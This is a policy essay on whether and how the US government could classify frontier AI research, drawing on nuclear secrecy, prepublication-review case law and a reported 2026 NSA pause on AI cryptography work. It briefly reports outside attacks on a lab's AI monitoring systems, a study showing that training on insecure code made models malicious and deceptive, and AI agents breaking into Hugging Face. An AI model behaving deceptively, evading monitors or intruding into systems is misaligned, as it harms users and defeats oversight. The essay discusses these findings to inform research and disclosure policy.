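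The usual procedures are also slow. Mark and Scher calculate that an agency can need up to 208 days just to get approval for a new form that collects information from companies. At the pace of early 2026, leading labs would release about four new frontier models in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from many of these procedures, which would let it keep up but would also remove some of the main ways to catch a bad rule.

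Keeping nuclear research secret from the start may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to. But many other things could explain that record. According to the U.S. Congress report, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in effect accepted that nuclear know-how was already public, and tried to control the materials instead.

### How well the nuclear analogy holds

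Nuclear secrecy at least concerns physical things, since the three subjects in the Act all relate to a weapon or to a few materials that an inspector can weigh. Even so, officials needed special rules for lasers and isotope separation, and senators couldn't separate basic science from technology.

AI research has no similarly clear boundary, because the same improvement in training might help a chatbot, a tumour detector and a hacking agent. A definition covering "all data concerning the training of general-purpose AI" would include university textbooks. Article VIII depends on words like "significantly" and "dramatically", but a researcher often can't tell how much a method helps until someone has tried it on a large model.

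The rule for isotope separation is a better model than born secrecy. Researchers could work openly until a result passed a stated threshold, such as matching an existing model with a tenth of the computing power, and then have to report it. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and small experiments might mislead researchers about whether a result had passed it. But a graduate student could at least know when the duty to report began. In 1957 a patent lawyer complained to Congress that only the declassification staff knew for certain which nuclear information was open, so outsiders hardly dared to publish an original thought.

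Nuclear research and AI also differ greatly in how many people hold the knowledge. When Congress wrote the Act, most of the important nuclear information was already inside a secret government project. Scher and colleagues give rough numbers for AI.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
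| Attendees at top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

A government could plausibly keep track of the first group and perhaps the second. That might be enough to protect one lab's newest method if few people had seen it, but not to control a whole field, because the basic ideas are in public papers and many of the people involved couldn't get a clearance.

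The volume of documents would also be a problem. The 120 reviewers of 1947 each handled about ten documents in a year. AI agents at a frontier lab can write more experiment reports than that in minutes, and any of them might contain a restricted result. The government could use AI to review the reports, but it would be trusting AI to decide what the public may know about AI.

The strongest apparent similarity between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is that both require scarce materials or equipment, but the barrier for AI falls as methods improve. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier training method is of limited use without a large cluster of chips, which are expensive and, if advanced, nearly all made by a few companies. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, would take two years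 to perform 10^24 operations. If training methods continued to become three times more efficient each year for five years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three days. That would be a 243-fold reduction in the computation required, and no discovery has reduced the need for plutonium by a similar factor.

AI secrets could do more harm than nuclear secrets if they leaked, because a thief would need less equipment to use them. The lower equipment requirement also means that more people can find the same secrets without stealing anything.

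In one striking case, nuclear secrecy worked even though rival scientists were studying the same question. In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American result. An AI lab might likewise benefit from hiding a finding that its rivals had wrongly ruled out.

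In 1942, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet uranium bomb. Frontier labs already publish little about their best methods, so it would be harder to notice if they suddenly stopped. But rivals would learn where to look from a law that named the restricted topics.

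Most nuclear secrets did not last. Britain, France and China built their own bombs, West German engineers built centrifuges, and Hansen wrote much the same description of the hydrogen bomb within months of Morland's. The scientists who supervised declassification had told the army in August 1946 that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

AI methods seem to spread even faster, given the estimated four-month gap between the best closed and open models. The commission's director of classification told Congress in 1953 that withholding reactor data was pointless once other countries had published it. An AI agency that followed this advice would often have to release a method within months of restricting it, whereas laser fusion researchers waited more than twenty years for such a release.

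## How classification limits what a lab may publish

A frontier lab can normally publish its own research without asking the government. It gives up part of that freedom when it signs a classified contract or when its staff get clearances. American courts rarely let the government stop an outsider from publishing, but they have consistently enforced promises to keep government secrets.

### Whom the limits bind, and for how long

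Five things can keep a lab or its researchers from publishing.

| Limit | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company and the staff who work on the contract | As long as the contract says, and for classified material until the government declassifies it |
| Pre-publication review | The person who signed, even in a new job | Usually for life |
| Criminal law | In principle anyone, in practice mostly people with clearances | As long as the information stays secret |
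| Court order | The people it names and those who help them | Until a court lifts it |
| Self-censorship | Anyone unsure where the boundary is | Indefinitely |

Under a classified contract, a company needs the contracting agency's approval before it publishes anything about the work, though a rival that has no such contract can publish the same result.

Pre-publication review is a duty to submit a text to the government for approval before publishing it. The duty still applies after a researcher moves to another lab, and its scope depends on which agreement the researcher signed. The standard non-disclosure agreement for people with clearances requires them to check with an official if they aren't sure whether something is classified. The agreement for compartmented intelligence also requires them to submit any writing that might contain or describe that intelligence.

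The Espionage Act can apply to people who have never held a US clearance. Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose American defence secrets. But prosecutions are uncommon, partly because a public trial can reveal or confirm more secrets. Mark and Scher note that agencies therefore tend to handle leaks through internal investigations and sanctions. A researcher who loses a clearance this way may have to leave a project without a court hearing.

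A lab may censor itself without any official action. It may know that the NSA's hacking benchmark is classified without knowing which of its own findings resemble the secret tests, and a cautious lawyer would tell the researchers to leave out anything that might be similar. According to Quist's *Declassifying Classified Information*, the Manhattan Project's leaders published the 1945 Smyth Report, the first public account of the bomb project, partly to show their scientists what they could discuss openly. That made it easier to protect the information that remained secret. An agency that classified some AI research could likewise publish a list of open topics, although the gaps in the list would give rivals a hint about what was classified.

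### What a signature gives up

In 1977, former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first. He had promised not to publish anything about the CIA without its approval, during or after his employment. The government didn't argue that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the promise and gave the government all of Snepp's profits from the book. Research papers rarely earn royalties, so a lab researcher who broke a similar promise would have more to fear from losing a clearance than from losing profits.

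The CIA borrowed the legal basis for its secrecy agreements from business. CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law* recounts that agency lawyers knew courts would enforce agreements that barred employees from revealing industrial processes, even after they left the company, and concluded that a government secrecy agreement should work the same way. Frontier labs also make their staff sign confidentiality agreements. A lab can waive its own agreement with an employee, but not the employee's secrecy agreement with the government.

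Authors who think a reviewer is wrong have to go to court before they publish. A former CIA officer who writes as "Ishmael Jones" published a critical book in 2008 after the agency's review board refused to clear it. Aftergood (2011) reported in *CIA Wins Ruling in Prepublication Review Dispute* that a judge later held the officer liable.

More recent challenges to the review system have also failed. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former national security officials argued that the rules were too vague and gave censors too much discretion. A district court dismissed the case in April 2020, and the federal appeals court that covers Virginia upheld the system in June 2021, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the appeals court accepted that the officials could sue because self-censorship was a sufficient injury, the Free Speech Center reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear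 the case in May 2022.

A lab shouldn't rely on objections to *Snepp*, because the lower courts continue to follow the decision. Critics reasonably object that the case concerned one officer at one agency and shouldn't govern today's much larger prepublication review system. Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp* says that system affects the speech of millions of people.

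A person who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may have to stay silent even about something that is already public. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, wanted to describe her early service in a memoir. She argued that the agency had disclosed the dates of that service in an unclassified letter about her retirement benefits, but an appeals court sided with the CIA, Courthouse News reported.

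Haynsworth (1975) explained the reasoning behind this kind of rule in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, a case about a book by Victor Marchetti, formerly of the CIA, and John Marks, formerly of the State Department. Strangers are free to repeat a rumour because they add nothing to its credibility, but a former official who repeats it confirms it. If a Chinese lab published a method that also appeared in a classified American assessment, a researcher who had read the assessment might be unable to say publicly whether the method worked.

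### The mixing problem

Suppose a lab describes a new training method to the NSA. The agency tests it, finds that models trained this way become unusually good at breaking into one type of industrial computer, and reports this in a Secret assessment. A researcher at the lab who has a clearance reads the assessment. Two months later, the researcher writes a paper about the method using only the lab's own data, and one paragraph reports the same hacking ability. The data are unclassified, but an official could suspect that the paragraph came from the assessment.

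Haynsworth dealt with a similar problem in the *Knopf* case. The CIA had first demanded 339 deletions from the book, then cut that to 168. The trial judge allowed the authors to publish seven of the disputed items. Some were facts they had learned outside their jobs, and others were facts they had learned at work but would have learned later "in any event".

Haynsworth agreed that the secrecy agreements covered only what the authors had learned through their jobs. But someone who first learned a secret at work couldn't publish it just because they came across it again elsewhere. He also adopted "a substantial presumption" that people had learned at work anything important they had access to there.

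Applied to the lab, this makes the order of events decisive.

| When the lab got the result | The researcher who read the assessment in May | A colleague who never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Probably free to publish it, if dated records exist | Free |
| June, from an experiment planned in April | Probably not free | Free |
| June, from an experiment the assessment suggested | Not free | At risk if the researcher passed on the idea |

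The restriction in the middle row is harsh. The researcher cannot publish the finding because they already knew the classified answer when the result came in, even though the lab would have run the experiment anyway. The researcher could still write the rest of the paper, and the colleague could publish the finding separately.

The *Knopf* ruling was about government employees, but in *Stillman* Judge Sullivan applied the same logic to contractors with clearances. Danny Stillman, a retired Los Alamos scientist, said he had learned some of the disputed facts on private trips to China, but Sullivan was persuaded that he would never have got the information without his clearances. A researcher at an AI lab has a better argument, because the lab's data would exist whether or not anyone there had a clearance. Sullivan also accepted that a secrecy agreement can't stop anyone from publishing unclassified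 information.

The lab would still need evidence that it did the work independently, and officials would probably ask for it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1976) explained that trade-secret law requires similar evidence from a company that is told a secret and then makes a very similar product.

Dated records are the simplest evidence. Before anyone reads the assessment, the lab can save its experiment logs, code and draft papers, and calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The lab sends the hashes to an outside timestamping service, which records the date without seeing the files. If an official later questions a result, the lab can produce the original file, and anyone can recalculate its hash to confirm that the file existed on that date.

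A hash doesn't show who had read what, so the lab also needs a log of who opened the assessment and when. The lab should keep the instructions those people later gave to colleagues and AI agents. If a researcher who had read the assessment asked an agent to run a test it suggested, the request itself might be classified.

Separate teams help because they keep the classified answer from the researchers. Computer companies did something similar in the 1980s to legally copy the basic software of IBM's personal computer. One team studied IBM's code and described what it did, and a second team that had never seen the code wrote a new version from the description. This worked because copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. Classification protects the information itself, so a lab's cleared readers couldn't give the other team even a summary.

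Checking the finished paper is also hard. A cleared colleague can compare it with the assessment, but asking the authors to delete a particular paragraph would reveal which finding matters. The safest course is to submit the paper before anyone at the lab reads the assessment. The lab would then have to wait to learn about a danger in its own model, and this may not be worth the delay if the danger is urgent.

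If the dispute reached court, the lab would have to argue against evidence it couldn't see. Under Haynsworth's ruling, the government has to show only that a fact qualifies for classification and appears in a document with a classification stamp. It doesn't have to identify who classified the fact or when. In Stillman's case, Sullivan read the agencies' explanations in private and gave their judgement "substantial deference".

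Stillman submitted the manuscript in January 2000 and lost his case in March 2007, with 23 passages still in dispute. The Energy Department, which knows the most about nuclear weapons design, had approved the entire book, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), but the CIA and the Pentagon still objected. An AI lab could likewise satisfy the agency that best understands its research and be blocked by another, and few AI methods would still be worth publishing after seven years.

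### Prior restraint on a lab that has signed nothing

The law is much more favourable to a lab with no contract and no cleared staff. Mark and Scher argue that if Congress let officials classify private AI research, enforcing the law would be a "classic prior restraint". In their account, the restraint begins when the government tries to stop publication, not when it classifies the research. The Nixon administration sought such a restraint in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court refused.

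Mark and Scher draw a demanding test from that case, under which the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The wording comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined, so it is influential but not the Court's formal holding. *The Progressive*, which concerned the hydrogen bomb, is the rare case in which a judge found the danger great enough.

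Publishing a training method would probably fail the test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Even if the method cut the cost of a frontier model by 90%, a reader would need chips and months of work to use it, and someone would then have to misuse the resulting model. The damage might be irreparable, since nobody can recall a published paper, but it would not be direct or immediate. A working attack on unpatched power-grid software could meet the test, because a reader could use it the same day.

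Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power, and that courts would want hard evidence of it. The evidence is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But a court would ask what harm a particular paper would cause, and the break-in shows only what existing models can do.

They think the government could restrict the release of models more easily than the publication of research. A licensing scheme could survive a court challenge if it set clear standards, required quick decisions, gave applicants access to the courts and made the government justify each refusal. They compare the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons with the risk in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful subjects, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

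A dispute over encryption in the 1990s also shows the difference between papers and models. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed an arms export licence. A district court ruled that source code, the version of a program that people read and write, was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed. The panel did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines are meant to read. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling.

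Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code because nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. A lab would therefore have a stronger right to explain its method than to post the finished model. They also warn that courts may protect a company's research less than a university's.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress, 2023) concerned a dispute closer to a lab's situation. Twitter wanted to publish how many secret national security demands for user data it had received in the second half of 2013. Federal law allowed only broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, and the FBI said the exact numbers were classified. Twitter argued for the high standard from the Pentagon Papers case. The court instead applied strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest,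 and found that the government met it.

The court also excused the government from the special procedures normally required of censors, because Twitter had received the information confidentially in a legitimate government process. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that this set aside a large body of law on prior restraint. One of Twitter's lawyers had passed a background check for the case, but the government refused to show him the classified evidence because it said he had no need to know it.

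The ruling gives a lab a rough line between what it learns from the government in confidence and what it finds out itself. A score on the NSA's benchmark, or the number of classified warnings the lab received, closely resembles Twitter's numbers. There is a stronger case for applying the Pentagon Papers test to the lab's own experiments. The more the government tells a lab in confidence, the more of what the lab might publish falls under the weaker protection.

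The government can't always avoid First Amendment limits by having people sign agreements. In March 2026, a federal judge blocked a Pentagon policy that required reporters to accept new restrictions or give up their press passes, Common Dreams reported. Unlike Snepp, those reporters hadn't been given access to secrets in exchange for a promise.

### Academic cryptography from 1977 to 1985

American officials have tried before to restrain researchers who worked without classified information. Governments did most serious work on codes until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and researchers at MIT soon developed a practical encryption system based on related ideas.

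In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society IEEE that its cryptography conferences might violate arms export rules. Nobody had banned anything, but the letter made Stanford's lawyers worry about the legal risk to two of Hellman's students, so Hellman presented their papers himself at a conference that October.

In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida's encryption device and on a telephone scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had built in Seattle with their own money. It withdrew both orders after public protests.

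The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could suggest changes, and authors could ignore them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research. Some cryptographers took part and others declined.

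The voluntary system was much better than the secrecy orders because authors kept the final decision. A similar system for frontier labs would be less voluntary in practice because the NSA now also decides which models count as covered frontier models. A lab might hesitate to ignore the agency's advice on a paper, or to refuse a request like the reported 2026 pause on some encryption research.

The wider argument about open science led to the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use, but a National Academy of Sciences panel had found in 1982 that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source of the leaks. Under this directive from President Reagan, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to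 the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies had to use classification, and they had to decide before awarding a grant whether it was needed.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in Physics Today, called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions under other US laws, including export controls.

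The directive would give a frontier lab little protection. It covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and expressly excludes proprietary research. It therefore protects a professor who tests a lab's safety claims with a federal grant much better than it protects the lab's own researchers. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for research it funds under contract, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

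Open cryptography had drawbacks for the NSA, because foreign targets could use the new methods too. It also produced the encryption that now protects online banking and shopping. Experts trust this encryption partly because thousands of outsiders have tried to break it.

### Outside checks and dangerous methods

Safety research depends on outside testing. A lab's staff can overlook a flaw in a monitor they built, so it was useful for David Rein of METR to attack Anthropic's monitoring systems. If the lab's results were classified, most academics and every foreign researcher without special permission could not reproduce them.

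Some safety findings are dangerous to publish, though. Mark and Scher cite a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. The paper gave anyone who wanted a malicious model a fairly simple way to make one, but every developer could also learn from it that a narrow change in training could have broad effects. OpenAI researchers later reproduced the effect and found that a small amount of further training on good examples could reverse it.

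Publishing was the right choice in that case because bad actors already had easier ways to make a model misbehave, and most developers didn't know about the danger. But a public paper should leave out a short set of prompts that reliably gets a widely used model to explain how to make a pathogen, because the risk would outweigh the benefit.

Training methods that make models more capable raise the hardest decisions about what to publish. Publishing one helps outsiders understand the models it produces, but it also helps competitors and foreign states build their own. Because methods spread quickly, keeping one secret may delay others by only a few months. That could be long enough to patch vulnerable software or strengthen a monitor, so a short delay in publication can make sense, but the usual ten years of classification is much harder to justify.

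The scientists who reviewed the Manhattan Project's secrets in 1945 also thought the right amount of secrecy depended on the timescale. *Declassifying Classified Information* recounts that they saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within two years can reasonably accept more secrecy about training methods than someone who expects it to take decades. But expecting rapid change is also a reason for more openness about safety failures, because there would be less time to find mistakes.

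## The NSA and AI cryptography research in 2026

In 2026 frontier labs voluntarily told the US government that their models were making rapid progress towards breaking encryption. This is the best available example of how such a disclosure works in practice. Anonymous sources told reporters that the NSA responded by asking the labs to stop the research, and that by December it was considering whether to require security clearances for it. The government and two of the labs have confirmed the disclosures, but nobody has officially confirmed the pause or the proposed rules.

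### The disclosures and the pause

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The two main methods are RSA, which relies on finding the prime factors of a huge number, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem. A much faster way to solve either problem would weaken every system that depends on it, and no single company could fix that with a software patch.

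In July, Anthropic was still publishing this kind of research, describing two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

More serious results stayed private. VandeHei reported that the labs and the administration had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

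The NSA then asked the labs to pause. The most detailed account is a Reuters story of December 6, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of its two unnamed sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. Reuters gave no month for OpenAI's halt, but *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) puts it in November too. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

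The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). "Pause" may therefore be too strong a word, since this request suggests the agency was willing to let some of the research continue as long as it could monitor it.

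### A week of public warnings

Rumours reached the public before any official warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes speculation in late November that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the 55-year-old question of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. A solution could have large consequences for encryption. Outside experts formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess code-breaking results found by AI. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) cautioned on November 30 that a result can be major news for cryptographers without exposing any real messages.

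The same day, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The papers included a theoretical attack that outside cryptographers found interesting but impractical. Anthropic had reportedly been on hold since October, so either it had finished this work earlier or the pause didn't cover it.

On December 2, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly confirmed that American companies had disclosed other, unpublished findings to the government. They said the findings affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI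 and Oracle publicly supported a faster transition, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

None of them named the affected algorithms, so experts had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone had found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

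An attack can break a curve in theory and still be too slow to use. The best published general attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. If a new attack took 2^100, it would be about 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need around 40,000 years to finish.

Without such details, people outside the government couldn't tell whether they had months or decades to act. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warnings and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not an emergency. Investors were less calm, and Wheatley reported that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value. NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement on December 3. It named no algorithms and, in Soghoian's reading, did not address the private findings.

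Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. The companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses, they said, were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

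The companies did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA. They said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which is consistent with a pause but doesn't confirm one. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection to the NSA's request.

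### The rules the NSA is considering

The Reuters story described three possible rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.

The second is closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic say they already do. The third would turn a voluntary disclosure into a duty. Its effect would depend largely on how long the agency could hold a finding, and Reuters reported no time limit. If the agency had to respond within two weeks, the rule would resemble the advance notice that security researchers often give software companies, but a lab might never be able to publish if the agency could hold a finding indefinitely.

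The clearance rule would be the biggest change. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and Reuters called the idea the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the failed encryption controls of the 1990s.

The NSA has shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether it meant them as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. "Sensitive cryptography work" could mean attacks on the handful of algorithms that protect most web traffic, or it could also cover much of number theory, which a lab may be using its models to study for other reasons.

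The evidence for different parts of the story varies a good deal.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Companies disclosed weaknesses in current cryptography | The government, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The findings pose no immediate threat to the public | The government, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Labs have restricted what their models can do in cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The NSA asked for a pause, and labs stopped work | Unnamed sources |
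| Further work is to go through a small team | Unnamed sources |
| The NSA has proposed clearances and a first look | Unnamed sources |

The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming that the government was directing the research. On a December 6 podcast, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

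The sources for the original reporting by Reuters and the Times described a request, but some later accounts go further. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that the NSA "directed" the three companies to limit their research, and Soghoian writes that the agency shut the research down. A lab may find it hard to refuse the agency that reviews its models, but as far as outsiders know, refusing would not be illegal.

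Democracy Now! also reports that it is unclear what legal authority the NSA has. Ordinary classification seems poorly suited, because Executive Order 13526 generally doesn't cover research that a company funded and did itself. That could change if the NSA gave classified advice to members of the small team, because their later work could then become classified too. A lab that agreed to such a team as a courtesy could end up with research that most of its own staff aren't allowed to read.

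Export controls are another possibility. The Commerce Department administers them, has historically restricted the spread of American cryptography, and used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. But export rules don't normally require an American researcher to hold a clearance. The government might also write the rules into a contract or agreement with each lab, which would bind only the labs that signed.

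### The risk of theft and the cost of stopping

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei, who notes that the labs are responsible for their own security. The danger is greater than with an ordinary software flaw because an adversary with a practical attack could read messages it copied years ago, and upgrading the encryption now wouldn't protect those messages. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an NSA press release warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

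Replacing encryption also takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and have every reason to hurry, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. There is therefore a very strong case for keeping the attack methods secret temporarily, stronger than the case for hiding a training method.

It is less clear that the research itself should stop. The labs had already restricted access to their findings, so a halt adds protection only by leaving fewer new findings to steal. It would also give defenders fewer warnings. If a model could have found a weakness in another widely used algorithm in November, perhaps nobody at the three labs was looking.

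Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts think the controls would damage national security. Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to the models' general ability, which the labs presumably kept improving while their cryptography work was on hold, so it would be wrong to conclude that the pause has used up two-thirds of the American lead. Still, the estimate suggests that secrecy gains little time. If it is roughly right, Chinese labs could have models as good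 as those that found the weaknesses within a few months of the American discovery. They would then need only enough computing power and the idea to look, which they already have from the public warnings.

The clearance rule would be hardest on foreign researchers. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, so labs would have to seek exemptions or restrict the work to American staff. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. Cryptography has long been an international field. Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, is Israeli, and under the rule he would presumably need an exemption to study RSA's weaknesses at an American lab.

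Critics also distrust the NSA, which would learn of weaknesses before everyone else. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. It could use a weakness for spying and delay the warning. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

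The design of the DES cipher is an older example of both roles. In the 1970s, IBM engineers working on it discovered a powerful new method of attack. They made DES resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. DES users had been protected all along, but for more than a decade the designers of other ciphers didn't know they had to defend against the attack.

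In December 2026, the NSA played a mainly defensive role. It urged a rapid move away from vulnerable encryption sooner than the companies expected. That move will eventually remove weaknesses the NSA could have exploited. VandeHei calls the government's handling smart and proactive, and argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff for the job. The NSA deserves some credit for the warning, but it still has not named the vulnerable algorithms, so a bank with ten systems to upgrade can't be sure which to replace first.

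### What the labs gave and received

The labs gave the government early notice of weaknesses in encryption that much of the economy depends on, though no law is known to have required it. Voluntary disclosure worked in the basic sense that the government had time to prepare a warning and the companies could start moving their own systems off the affected encryption.

In return, the labs got a say in the timing and content of public statements, and official backing when the rumours became alarming. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised their cooperation on December 5, and an unnamed official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained". But if the anonymous accounts are right, the labs also lost weeks of research and received draft rules that could exclude some of their best people from the work. There is no public evidence that the government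 promised them an end date for the pause.

The labs could still publish a fair amount. Anthropic released its lattice papers, and both companies could say that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. They withheld the methods, the dates and the names of the algorithms. Because the labs consulted the government closely, outsiders can't tell which of these omissions were the labs' own choice, though a responsible lab might well have made all of them without being asked.

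Soghoian understands that experts outside the labs who know the details have also sworn to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they speak. The people best able to judge the government's advice therefore can't discuss it in public. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

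The next lab with an alarming result will know what happened to these three. It might report the result anyway, out of concern for the public or to stay on good terms with officials. Or it might wait until its own research is finished, or avoid looking for such results. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before releasing them. If a pause or a clearance rule covered those tests, a lab could release a model before either it or the NSA knew what cryptography the model could break.

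## Protecting disclosures without classifying them

Existing law can keep a lab's report from competitors and the public without classifying it, by forbidding officials to share it. This mostly leaves the lab free to publish its research and hire whom it likes. But the law does little to stop a foreign state from stealing the report, so an agency also has to store its copy securely.

### Four federal protections

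The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab's compute breakdown should qualify easily if the lab gets that promise in writing. A 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to warn a company before releasing such information, and the company can sue to stop the release.

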